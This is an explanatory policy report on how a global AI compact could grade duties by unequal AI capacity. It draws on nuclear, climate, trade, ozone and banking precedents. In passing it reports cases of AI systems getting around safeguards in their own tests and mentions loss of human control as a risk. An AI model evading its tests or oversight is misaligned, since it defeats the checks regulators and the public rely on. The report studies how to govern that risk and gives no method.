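# Differentiated Obligations in a Global AI Compact: How Unequal AI Capacity Would Be Assessed

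## What are differentiated obligations, and why are they proposed for AI?

Differentiated obligations are duties that vary among the participants in a single international agreement, according to a stated criterion. In an AI agreement, for instance, a state whose companies build the most powerful systems might have to have them tested before release, while a state with no such companies might only have to report accidents. Environmental lawyers call the general idea "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all states share a duty but owe different shares of it.

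A compact, in this context, is an international agreement on AI, binding or not, that sets shared duties for its participants. As of December 2026 governments have not agreed one that grades duties by AI capacity. They do talk about AI a great deal. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the subject came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, when only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. (The US government, for its part, warned that month against any drift toward global governance.)

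Anyone drafting a compact has to decide whether countries such as the United States and Malawi should take on identical duties and, if not, how to decide each state's duties. Assigning different duties is hard because "AI capacity" covers several abilities, and a state can have some without the others.

### Building, using and regulating

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

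Rough arithmetic shows why large computer clusters matter so much. If a training run takes 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and each specialised chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finishes in about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years, by which time the model would be largely obsolete.

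AI development capacity is the ability to build advanced systems of this kind. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, lists energy, compute, data, talent and capital as the "full stack" that frontier development needs. Most developing countries fall short on all five, and fixing one alone does little. Donated hardware, for example, is useless without power, connections and engineers. If that is right, a country's capacity depends on its scarcest input, and a score that added the inputs together would overrate countries with plenty of one and none of another.

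Using AI takes much less. A health ministry can rent access to a foreign model or adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for download. Regulating AI instead takes laws, trained officials and some way of checking developers' claims, and a state can have all of these without having any frontier developers.

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, bases a theory of "demand-side governance" on this gap between building and regulating. In this theory, states with large markets or large public purchasing budgets can set safety conditions for any system that operates within their borders, wherever its developer is based. Its examples include Brazil and South Africa, as large emerging markets, and the United Arab Emirates, as an investor in AI infrastructure.

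The distinction matters for assessment because several well-known rankings emphasize countries' ability to use and regulate AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cite two such rankings, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Both are composite indices, which weight and add several indicators to produce a single score. A high score on either is good evidence that a country can adopt AI well, but weak evidence that the next frontier model will come from there.

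### How concentrated building is

Building is far more concentrated than use. The clearest recent figures come from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. (The General Assembly set up the dialogue by resolution, following a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.) In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's co-chair gives these numbers:

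| | Notable AI models produced in 2025 | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | roughly 75% |
| China | 35 | about 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | about 10% (the remainder) |

Two countries produced 94 of the 107 models (88%) and held about 90% of the computing power. That leaves only 13 models for the other 191 UN members, so the great majority of states produced none.

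Both columns rank the countries in the same order, but the United States leads China by five to one in computing power and by less than two to one in models. Chinese developers may produce more models per chip, rent machines abroad, or use clusters missing from the list. American companies may use more of their computing power to serve customers, or concentrate it in fewer, larger training runs. We can't tell from these figures which explanations are right. A compact that graded countries on computing power would treat China quite differently from one that graded them on models.

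Whoever compiles a list of "notable" models decides which ones qualify, and a notable model need not be a frontier model. Counts of "known" clusters omit any that governments or companies have not disclosed. A cluster can count toward the host state, where the computers are, or the home state of the company that owns it, so an American company's data centre in the Gulf could count toward either the Gulf state or the United States.

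Even so, capacity is very unequal. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that the whole of Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Chips for AI work often cost African countries 10 to 30 times what they cost developed countries, relative to income per person. If a compact sorted states into tiers (groups that carry the same duties) purely by capacity to build, the top tier would contain only the United States and China, plus perhaps a few European states, since Stauffacher counts Europe among the places where someone holds the full stack. Most of the disagreement would be about the countries just below that tier.

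The Costa Rican co-chair also argued from the same numbers that whoever owns the computers produces most of the evidence about AI risk, and so has more influence over which dangers are measured, which tests count and which languages they cover. A grading system that relied on this evidence would depend on the participants it was meant to grade.

### What an agreement can vary

Negotiators who want to treat participants differently have four things to work with.

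Most obviously, duties can differ in their **content**. A compact could require developers of frontier models to test each one for dangerous abilities before release, but exempt a company that adapts a small open model to give crop advice in Swahili. Drafters usually do this with a threshold, a stated value above which the heavier duties apply.

They can also vary the **timing**. In the United Nations transcript, the Costa Rican co-chair wants all countries to reach a practical minimum of compatibility in areas such as risk classification, testing and incident reporting, but would let them "sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity". All countries would end up with the same duty, but on different dates. This only works if there is a rule for graduation, the move from a lighter tier to a heavier one as capacity grows, because otherwise a delay can become an exemption.

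The third is **support**. Stauffacher proposes regional computing centres under shared governance, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that none would build alone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest dedicated AI development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed capacity-building targets.

Finally, an agreement can vary how much **say** participants have in decisions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want the leading developers to be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and "affected parties" to have effective rights to supervise them. For example, a state with no AI industry might be able to demand to see, and formally question, the risk assessment of a model built in another country.

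A state could have light duties but still receive generous support and a full vote, and many of the proposed bargains look roughly like that. Stauffacher thinks such a trade is unavoidable because most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder". Stauffacher's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher admits the model is slightly awkward, because much of the Global South believes that the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise.

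### Two reasons for unequal duties

People defend differentiation for two separate reasons, and often run them together.

One argument for differentiated obligations is based on who creates the risk. If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape human control, the people who chose to build it should be responsible for keeping it safe. This is practical as well as moral, because developers know their own models best and can change or withhold a model before anyone else uses it. A voluntary version already exists. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies signed on to a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration places a particular obligation on those who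 build the models.

The other reason given is that states differ in their means to comply, which makes equal duties unfair even where nobody is to blame for anything. Regulators, testing laboratories and paperwork cost money and require skilled staff, and a requirement that a rich state can easily afford can use up a poor state's whole budget for digital policy. At the Geneva dialogue, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, pointed out that a patchwork of national rules most burdens small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the decisions behind them.

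For a country like Malawi, both reasons support light obligations, because it creates no frontier risk and has little money. For the United States, both support heavy ones. The two reasons conflict when Norway is compared with China. Norwegian income per person is several times China's, but Norway has no frontier developer, whereas Chinese institutions produced 35 of the notable models of 2025. China would owe a great deal and Norway almost nothing if obligations depended on who creates the risk, but Norway would bear the larger burden per person if they depended on means. A Chinese negotiator would presumably insist on measuring means per person, and a Norwegian one would presumably reply that China's government can afford as many testing laboratories as it wants.

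The disagreement affects what a compact should measure. If obligations differ because of responsibility for risk, the compact needs to measure what a state's developers build, and the differences should mostly be in the content of duties. Lack of means, which mostly justifies giving states more time and help, has to be measured through income and institutions. A single scale of "AI capacity" used for both purposes would misclassify some countries, most likely China. Using two scales would complicate negotiations, but the results would be easier to defend.

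Neither reason justifies a complete exemption for anyone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh invoke the "barrel effect", the idea that a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, to argue that one country's regulatory gap could grow into a risk for all the others. This limits the analogy with sharing costs. If a poor country pays less into a common fund, richer ones can make up the difference, but they cannot so easily make up for a dangerous model that someone trains or runs where nobody checks. So the lighter tier would still need some minimum duties, and other countries would have a partly self-interested reason to help its members meet them.

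### The proposals so far

Two of the current proposals include a numerical criterion, but in both it applies to models rather than countries. The only proposal that would clearly classify countries lists its criteria without giving values for them.

The Strategic Foresight Group launched its plan for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It deals with four kinds of danger: AI-powered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over autonomous systems. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) sets out its five pillars:

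- an international accord that defines unacceptable uses, such as AI systems that enable weapons of mass destruction
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and newly found vulnerabilities
- a multilateral insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering high-risk systems
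- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer before release

Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, said at the launch, according to ICT4Peace, that countries could agree on training compute of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the level for deciding which models are high-risk. There is no equivalent threshold for states. The group's executive summary lists "proportional risk governance" and "shared responsibility" among its principles but does not use either to rank countries. Instead, it divides states by role, with those that host developers regulating supply and those that import AI regulating demand. This has the advantage of giving every state something to do, but it leaves open how much a poor importer must do.

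The argument that the plan is feasible relies on a claim that governments' approaches to AI safety are converging. ICT4Peace's launch notice, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), reports that jurisdictions as different as the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil are adopting complementary safeguards against the worst risks. That may well be true of their domestic rules, but it is weak evidence that the same governments would accept obligations from outside, which is a much bigger step.

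Stauffacher's own plan, also from July 2026, has three layers. The core is a narrow binding agreement on extreme risks that cross borders. The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared test methods and common formats for incident reports. National governments keep control of everything else, from content rules to industrial policy. The precedent is banking after the 2008 crisis, when regulators agreed on tougher international standards for the banks whose failure could bring down the global system and left the rest to national supervisors. They chose which banks would face the tougher standards using numerical thresholds and judgement about matters such as how entangled a bank was with others.

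Stauffacher proposes the same mixture for AI, pairing the compute range that Waslekar named with "demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art". The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. This is the most specific grading method among the proposals, but its definition does not include a test for the capability. And if a model has to meet both conditions, a dangerous model trained with less compute would not be covered. The method deliberately ignores nationality, so American, Chinese and European models above the threshold would all carry the same obligations. Stauffacher considers this the only basis on which rivals could negotiate.

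Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh come closest to traditional differentiation between countries. Their November 2025 report calls for a mechanism for sharing responsibility "based on each country's development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". The principle is clear enough, but the passage gives no indicators, weights or cut-off values for the three criteria, so a negotiator could not yet use it to classify countries. It also does not explain what should happen when the criteria conflict, as they would for China, where technological capacity is very high and income per person is middling.

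The two diplomatic initiatives of September 2026 are vaguer still. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes a framework convention as a broad treaty that settles principles and institutions first and provides the structure for later action. Balakrishnan said that any lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake, whether or not they have the most advanced models. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as examples at an Asia Society event. The climate convention sorts its members into groups, but Balakrishnan does not propose copying that feature in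 either report.

Finland and Norway led the other initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. It responds to recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their own tests. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission back mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Singapore also joined. Garekar describes the aim as binding government oversight in place of self-regulation by companies, and mentions no rule for deciding which models count as frontier or whether states would have different duties. The call would still differentiate in effect, because mandatory testing would fall on the developers of frontier models, who are mostly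 American and Chinese according to the 2025 figures.

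## How have earlier treaties sorted countries into groups?

Treaties on nuclear weapons, climate, trade and ozone have working rules for sorting states, as does an agreement among bank regulators, but the AI proposals so far do not. These rules differ most in how a participant moves from lighter duties to heavier ones. This matters a lot for AI because a country with no frontier developer this year might have one next year.

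| Method | Main example | How a participant takes on heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Non-Proliferation Treaty | It can't change group without an amendment |
| Fixed list | Climate convention and Kyoto Protocol | Other parties agree to add it, and it consents |
| Self-chosen commitments | Paris Agreement | It writes itself a tougher plan |
| Self-designation | World Trade Organization | It gives up benefits voluntarily |
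| Numerical line | Montreal Protocol | Its extra time runs out |
| Scored index | Basel Committee's rules for global banks | Its score rises in the yearly assessment |

### The origins of the principle

The idea of common but differentiated responsibilities grew out of older agreements about shared resources. A 1949 convention on tuna in the eastern Pacific treated the fish as a common concern of the countries that caught them, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". The 1972 Stockholm declaration made the case for differentiating, warning that environmental standards suited to the most advanced countries could have unwarranted social costs in developing ones.

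Governments combined the two ideas at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Article 3 of the climate convention, countries should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead.

The 1992 climate convention's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" covers both responsibility for the problem and the means to deal with it. Drafters could treat the two as one at the time, because the countries that had burned the most coal and oil were mostly also the richest. Responsibility and means matched less well as China industrialised. In AI they have differed from the start, as the comparison between China and Norway shows.

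### A fixed date: nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sorts states by a single past event. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

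The rule takes little judgment to apply, because nuclear explosions are difficult to hide. The cutoff date was also eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could read the text and then test a bomb in time to qualify.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others get them, but they need not admit inspectors. (Both groups undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.) The states with the greatest capacity therefore have the lighter inspection duties, which is the opposite of what most people propose for AI.

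The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can move into that group. India exploded a device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, but they could join the treaty only by disarming, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Changing the date would take a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so any of the five could block the change.

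The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which groups states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, has had mixed results. Nearly every state joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty rather than to alliances or cost. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, so the treaty has done little to restrain the arsenals that appeared after the cut-off date.

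### A fixed list: the climate annexes

The climate convention listed countries by name in two annexes. Annex I contained the countries that were then members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, along with Russia and other formerly communist countries of Europe. Annex II contained only the OECD members, which also had to help pay developing countries' costs. The convention gave no income or emissions threshold for either list, so nobody could tell from the text when another country should be added.

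The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for nearly the same countries. Its Annex B capped each country's average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 at a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The cap was 92% for the European Union and 93% for the United States. Developing countries had no caps.

A country could move up only if it agreed to. The convention allowed changes to the annexes "with the approval of the Party concerned", and Kyoto required a country's written consent before the parties changed its target. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s without joining Annex I or Annex II. Belarus asked for a target and the other parties approved one in 2006, but too few of them ratified the change for it to take effect. Moving down was easier. Turkey persuaded the parties to take it off Annex II in 2001.

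Meanwhile the unlisted countries' emissions grew quickly. China passed the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before Kyoto's first limits began to apply, and had no obligation to cut its emissions. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any agreement that set limits for rich countries without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, which left limits on only around 15% of world emissions.

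Developing countries reasonably pointed out that their emissions per person were still much lower, and argued that they needed these emissions for survival, whereas much of what rich countries emitted was for luxuries. But a list with two groups had no suitable category for a country with low income per person and enormous total emissions. In 2012 Todd Stern, then the US climate envoy, argued for a continuum instead, with each country acting according to its own circumstances and abilities.

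### Self-chosen commitments: the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 more or less adopted Stern's approach. Every party, rich or poor, has to write its own climate plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and submit a new one every five years. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no outside body decides whether it does. Experts review countries' progress reports, and a compliance committee can take up missing plans but cannot punish anyone.

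The Paris Agreement keeps a softer version of the old division between developed and developing countries. It says developed countries "should" lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, and encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time. The draft said "shall" until the final hours in Paris, but American negotiators objected because a legal duty might have needed the Senate's approval. Developed countries must still provide finance, although the agreement doesn't list them or define the term. Reporting rules apply to all countries, with flexibility for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity.

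Under the Paris Agreement, a country graduates to heavier obligations gradually and by its own choice, each time it writes a more demanding plan. Almost every state joined, and China and India submitted targets, which they had never done under the earlier system of annexes. But nothing required the plans to add up to the agreement's temperature goal, and together they have fallen well short of it. The system also failed to keep the United States in the agreement, which it left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

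An AI compact built this way would be comparatively easy to sign. It would be least reliable among the states with frontier developers, where a single weak plan could do the most damage.

### Self-designation: the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide for themselves whether to claim developing-country status, and the WTO agreements contain no general definition of the term. Other members can object when a country claims a particular benefit, but they have no procedure for reclassifying it. The status is valuable because the agreements contain about 150 provisions for "special and differential treatment", such as longer periods for carrying out new rules, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*.

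The World Trade Organization has no rule for when a country stops counting as developing. China joined in 2001, became the world's largest exporter of goods in 2009, and continued to call itself a developing country. In 2019, under pressure from the United States, Brazil and South Korea said they would not seek special treatment in future negotiations.

China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that China, "as a responsible major developing country", would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, according to *China safeguards multilateral trade, advances GDI* (2025) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. WTO's *Statement by DG Okonjo-Iweala* (2025) welcomed the decision, and Fortune (2025) reported that it removed a point of contention with the United States that had held up WTO reform.

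Li promised that China would not claim new benefits as a developing nation, which left its benefits under existing agreements in place. Fortune's summary, that China would no longer claim the benefits available to developing nations, is therefore too broad. China also still called itself a developing country. The next day, a Chinese delegate in Geneva presented the decision as showing the commitment of "a major developing country", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025).

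That distinction suggests a way of negotiating with China over AI. A government may accept heavier duties more readily if it does not also have to concede that it has changed category. The weakness of this approach is that other countries had to wait 24 years for China to volunteer.

The WTO does use outside criteria for one group, the least developed countries, which it takes from the UN's list. Every three years, a UN committee reviews each country's income per person, its health and education, and its vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally has to pass two reviews in a row, and then usually gets three years to prepare before it leaves the list. The process is predictable but deliberately slow, because the committee wants to be sure that a country's progress will last.

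### A numerical line: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its *Article 5*, as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now publishes it, gave some developing countries ten extra years to comply with the original controls. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals in Annex A, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It had to meet this test when it joined or at some time before 1 January 1999. The original 1987 wording gave this deadline as ten years after the protocol came into force.

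The parties administer the rule together, using figures that each government reports. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The article does not define "developing country", so the parties had to agree separately on which countries counted as developing.

The same 0.3 kilograms per person was also a ceiling on consumption. A developing country of 50 million people could consume at most 15,000 tonnes a year, and one of a billion people could consume 300,000. The baseline for a country's later cuts was either this ceiling or its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower, so if the smaller country averaged 9,000 tonnes, its baseline was 9,000. The 1987 text had already named those years, so a country could raise its baseline, up to the ceiling, by using more CFCs during them.

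Developing countries' duties increased on set dates, without any country having to change groups. Rich countries had to end their use of CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010.

The parties repeated this design for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013 at their average for 2009 and 2010. The limit fell to 90% of that baseline in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025, and will be zero from 2030, with small allowances for uses such as servicing old equipment. Developing countries follow one of two timetables for hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate rather than damage ozone. Most had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must cut it to 20% of their baseline by 2045. A smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, must freeze in 2028 and reach 15% by 2047.

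A developing country that cannot comply because promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the protocol's secretariat. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and world consumption of the original ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%. This is only partly due to the protocol's timetable. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes turned out to be available, a fund paid many of the poorer countries' costs, and the protocol restricted trade with outsiders. But the protocol does show that lighter obligations for one group of countries can end on schedule, without a dispute over each country's status.

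### A scored index: globally important banks

Stauffacher takes the bank standards as a precedent for AI, but they grade companies rather than countries. They require the most important banks to hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, devised a scoring method to identify these banks. The committee's standards are not binding treaties, so governments apply them through their own laws.

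The rules in force since January 2021, in Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, measure how much harm a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignore how likely it is to fail. They start with a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each of 13 indicators, divide the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points.
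2. Average the indicators within each of five categories. (One category, substitutability, has unequal weights and a maximum of 500 points.)
3. Average the five category scores, so that each counts for 20%, and round to the nearest whole number.

Substitutability means how hard it would be for other firms to take over the bank's services. Here is the calculation for an invented bank:

| Category | Points for each indicator | Category score |
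|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 300, liabilities 200 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms 200, debts to them 150, securities issued 250 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients 1,200, payments 600, underwriting 200, trading volume 400 | 700, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 200, hard-to-value assets 400, securities held for trading or sale 300 | 300 |

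In the substitutability row, client assets and payments each count for a third of the category, and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth. The uncapped score is therefore 400 + 200 + 33.3 + 66.7 = 700, which the cap lowers to 500. The final score is the average of the five category scores, (200 + 250 + 200 + 500 + 300) ÷ 5 = 290.

A bank with 130 points or more counts as globally systemically important. Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* divides these banks into tiers, which it calls buckets, and sets the extra capital for each as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more):

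| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

With 290 points, the invented bank is in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, it has to hold an extra €12 billion. Without the cap on substitutability, it would have scored 330, been in bucket 3 and needed an extra €16 billion. The committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the substitutability category affected banks with dominant payment and custody businesses more than it had intended.

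Supervisors can override the formula only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. To guard against favouritism, supervisors need stronger justification to lighten the requirement for a bank from their own country or to increase it for a foreign bank. National authorities and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, make the final decision in consultation with the committee.

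The assessment happens every year, and a bank that scores high enough moves to a higher bucket even if it or its government objects. It then has 12 months to raise the extra capital. A bank that moves down gets a lower capital requirement immediately, unless its national authority delays the change. The committee set the thresholds so that the top bucket started empty. If a bank enters that bucket, the rules add another above it with a requirement one percentage point higher, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to grow more dangerous.

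The list changes slowly. FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) included 29 banks, three of which had changed bucket. The same 29 appeared in November 2026. The Chinese financial outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was alone in bucket 4, that bucket 5 was empty, and that changes in complexity moved scores the most. Only two banks changed bucket. Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% and MUFG's falls to 1%.

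The committee has kept the same thresholds since the end of 2012, and they have not become obsolete, because scores are shares of a total. The figures in Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* put the sample's total exposures at €66 trillion at the end of 2013 and €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that grew by the same 69% would have kept the same score for size. The drawback is that if all the banks became more dangerous at the same rate, nobody's score would rise. (Some banks also trim their balance sheets just before the year-end measurement.)

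### When capacity brings power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses technological capacity to assign some of the seats on its Board of Governors, the agency's main policymaking body. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board gives seats on the next Board to "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The full membership elects the other 22 members. The Statute does not explain how to measure "most advanced", so the outgoing Board's members decide, and they may well choose themselves.

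Governments objected to ranking by capacity before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives, describes the negotiations of 1955 and 1956. Denmark warned that one category of reserved seats would create "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India feared that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce a colonial situation for the atomic age. Egypt wanted countries that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, argued that producers had a right to be represented.

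In later arguments, governments again tended to favour criteria on which they did well. In 1977 the United States wanted technological advancement and financial contributions to count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be absurd for regions containing the main uranium producers to go unheard.

Attempts to settle the matter with a formula failed. Mayhew describes a working group that tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single factor would do. In the 1990s an expert group reached fair agreement on which criteria should count, but could not agree on their weights. Members had, however, adopted an amendment in 1984 that added a tenth seat for the most advanced countries, intended for China.

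In 1999 the members adopted a broader reform that would expand the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it has still not come into force. Besides the usual ratifications, it needs 90% majorities to approve a list that assigns every member to a region. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft of this list existed. Some said that having one would be too sensitive, while others said that there were several drafts.

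The bank supervisors also had to choose weights, and they gave each category 20%. That choice is no more scientific than the ones the nuclear experts rejected. It was probably easier because specialists made it, and because it determined a company's capital requirement rather than a country's rank and voting power. An AI compact that used one score to assign both duties and seats would give governments two conflicting reasons to fight over every indicator. A state might want to look weak to limit its duties and strong to gain seats.

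### What carries over to AI

Fixed dates and lists would be a bad basis for an AI compact. About 14 years after the climate annexes were drawn up, the largest emitter of carbon dioxide was a country without a target. AI capacity changes within months, and a state could acquire a good deal of it by attracting one company. The compact would need a way to move states or developers into groups with heavier obligations without their consent, because countries have rarely volunteered for such moves under the climate annexes.

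The Montreal Protocol's temporary delay would suit duties that are hard mainly because they require new institutions, such as a regulator or a system for reporting accidents. It would suit the testing of frontier models poorly, because one untested model could do serious harm soon after release. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so the world could tolerate some extra years of modest CFC use in poorer countries. A per-person threshold would make even less sense for testing. The same model is as dangerous in Singapore as in India, but it would count more than 200 times as heavily per head in Singapore.

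Scoring countries by their shares each year, as the Basel method does with banks, is more promising. The formula would give the United States about 7,500 points, China about 1,500 and all other states about 1,000 combined, based on the computing power figures from the UN's Geneva dialogue. At the cutoff of 130 points used for banks, at most seven other states could reach the graded group. Negotiators would not have to revise the cutoff whenever the world's computing power doubled. They would still want an absolute limit as well, because a country's share can stay flat while its models become much more dangerous.

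The banking timetable would be far too slow for AI, though. BNP Paribas (2026) announced on 25 November 2026 that its new classification reflects data from the end of 2025 and that the higher requirement applies from 1 January 2028. An AI developer on this schedule would take on its new duties two years after the measurement, and could have replaced its models several times by then. Heavier duties for frontier models would have to begin when training crosses the threshold, or earlier, based on the developer's plans. It might also be unwise to lift duties as soon as a participant's score falls, because a model that people have already downloaded doesn't become safer when its developer falls behind, whereas a bank that shrinks does become less dangerous to the financial system.

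Private ownership is the other big difference from most of these treaties. The nuclear and ozone agreements count things that governments can control on their own territory, such as uranium or tonnes of CFCs, but an AI company can have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. Bank regulators dealt with a similar problem by scoring each corporate group worldwide, while also letting host countries apply the requirement to local subsidiaries. They could do this because large banks already had licences that could be revoked, supervisors with access to their records, and fairly standardised accounts. Most governments have no comparable arrangements for AI developers.

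## Should a compact grade countries, developers or models?

A compact could attach its heavier duties to a state, to a company that builds AI, or to a particular model. Most treaties grade states and the Basel Committee grades companies, while the numerical thresholds proposed for AI so far apply to models. The choice matters because a single model can involve several countries and more than one developer. For example, an American company can train a model in a data centre in the Gulf and publish it for download, and a programmer in Nairobi can modify it the same day.

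### The case for each

States are the obvious candidates for grading because only states and a few other bodies, such as the European Union, can join treaties. States can also pass laws, inspect companies and fine them. If a state breaks its commitments, other governments can put pressure on it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to act. They derive it from the right to life in human rights law and from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments shouldn't put off preventing grave and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. If their argument is right, the duty applies to Malawi as well as to the United States, so it supports a minimum for every state but doesn't help much with grading.

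Private companies train most frontier models, and international law does not automatically make a state answerable for what those companies do. Roughly, a state answers for its own officials and for anyone acting under its direction or control. It answers for other people's conduct only if it adopts that conduct as its own or fails in a separate duty to prevent it. Putting the United States in the top tier would therefore achieve little unless the compact also specified what the US government must make its developers do.

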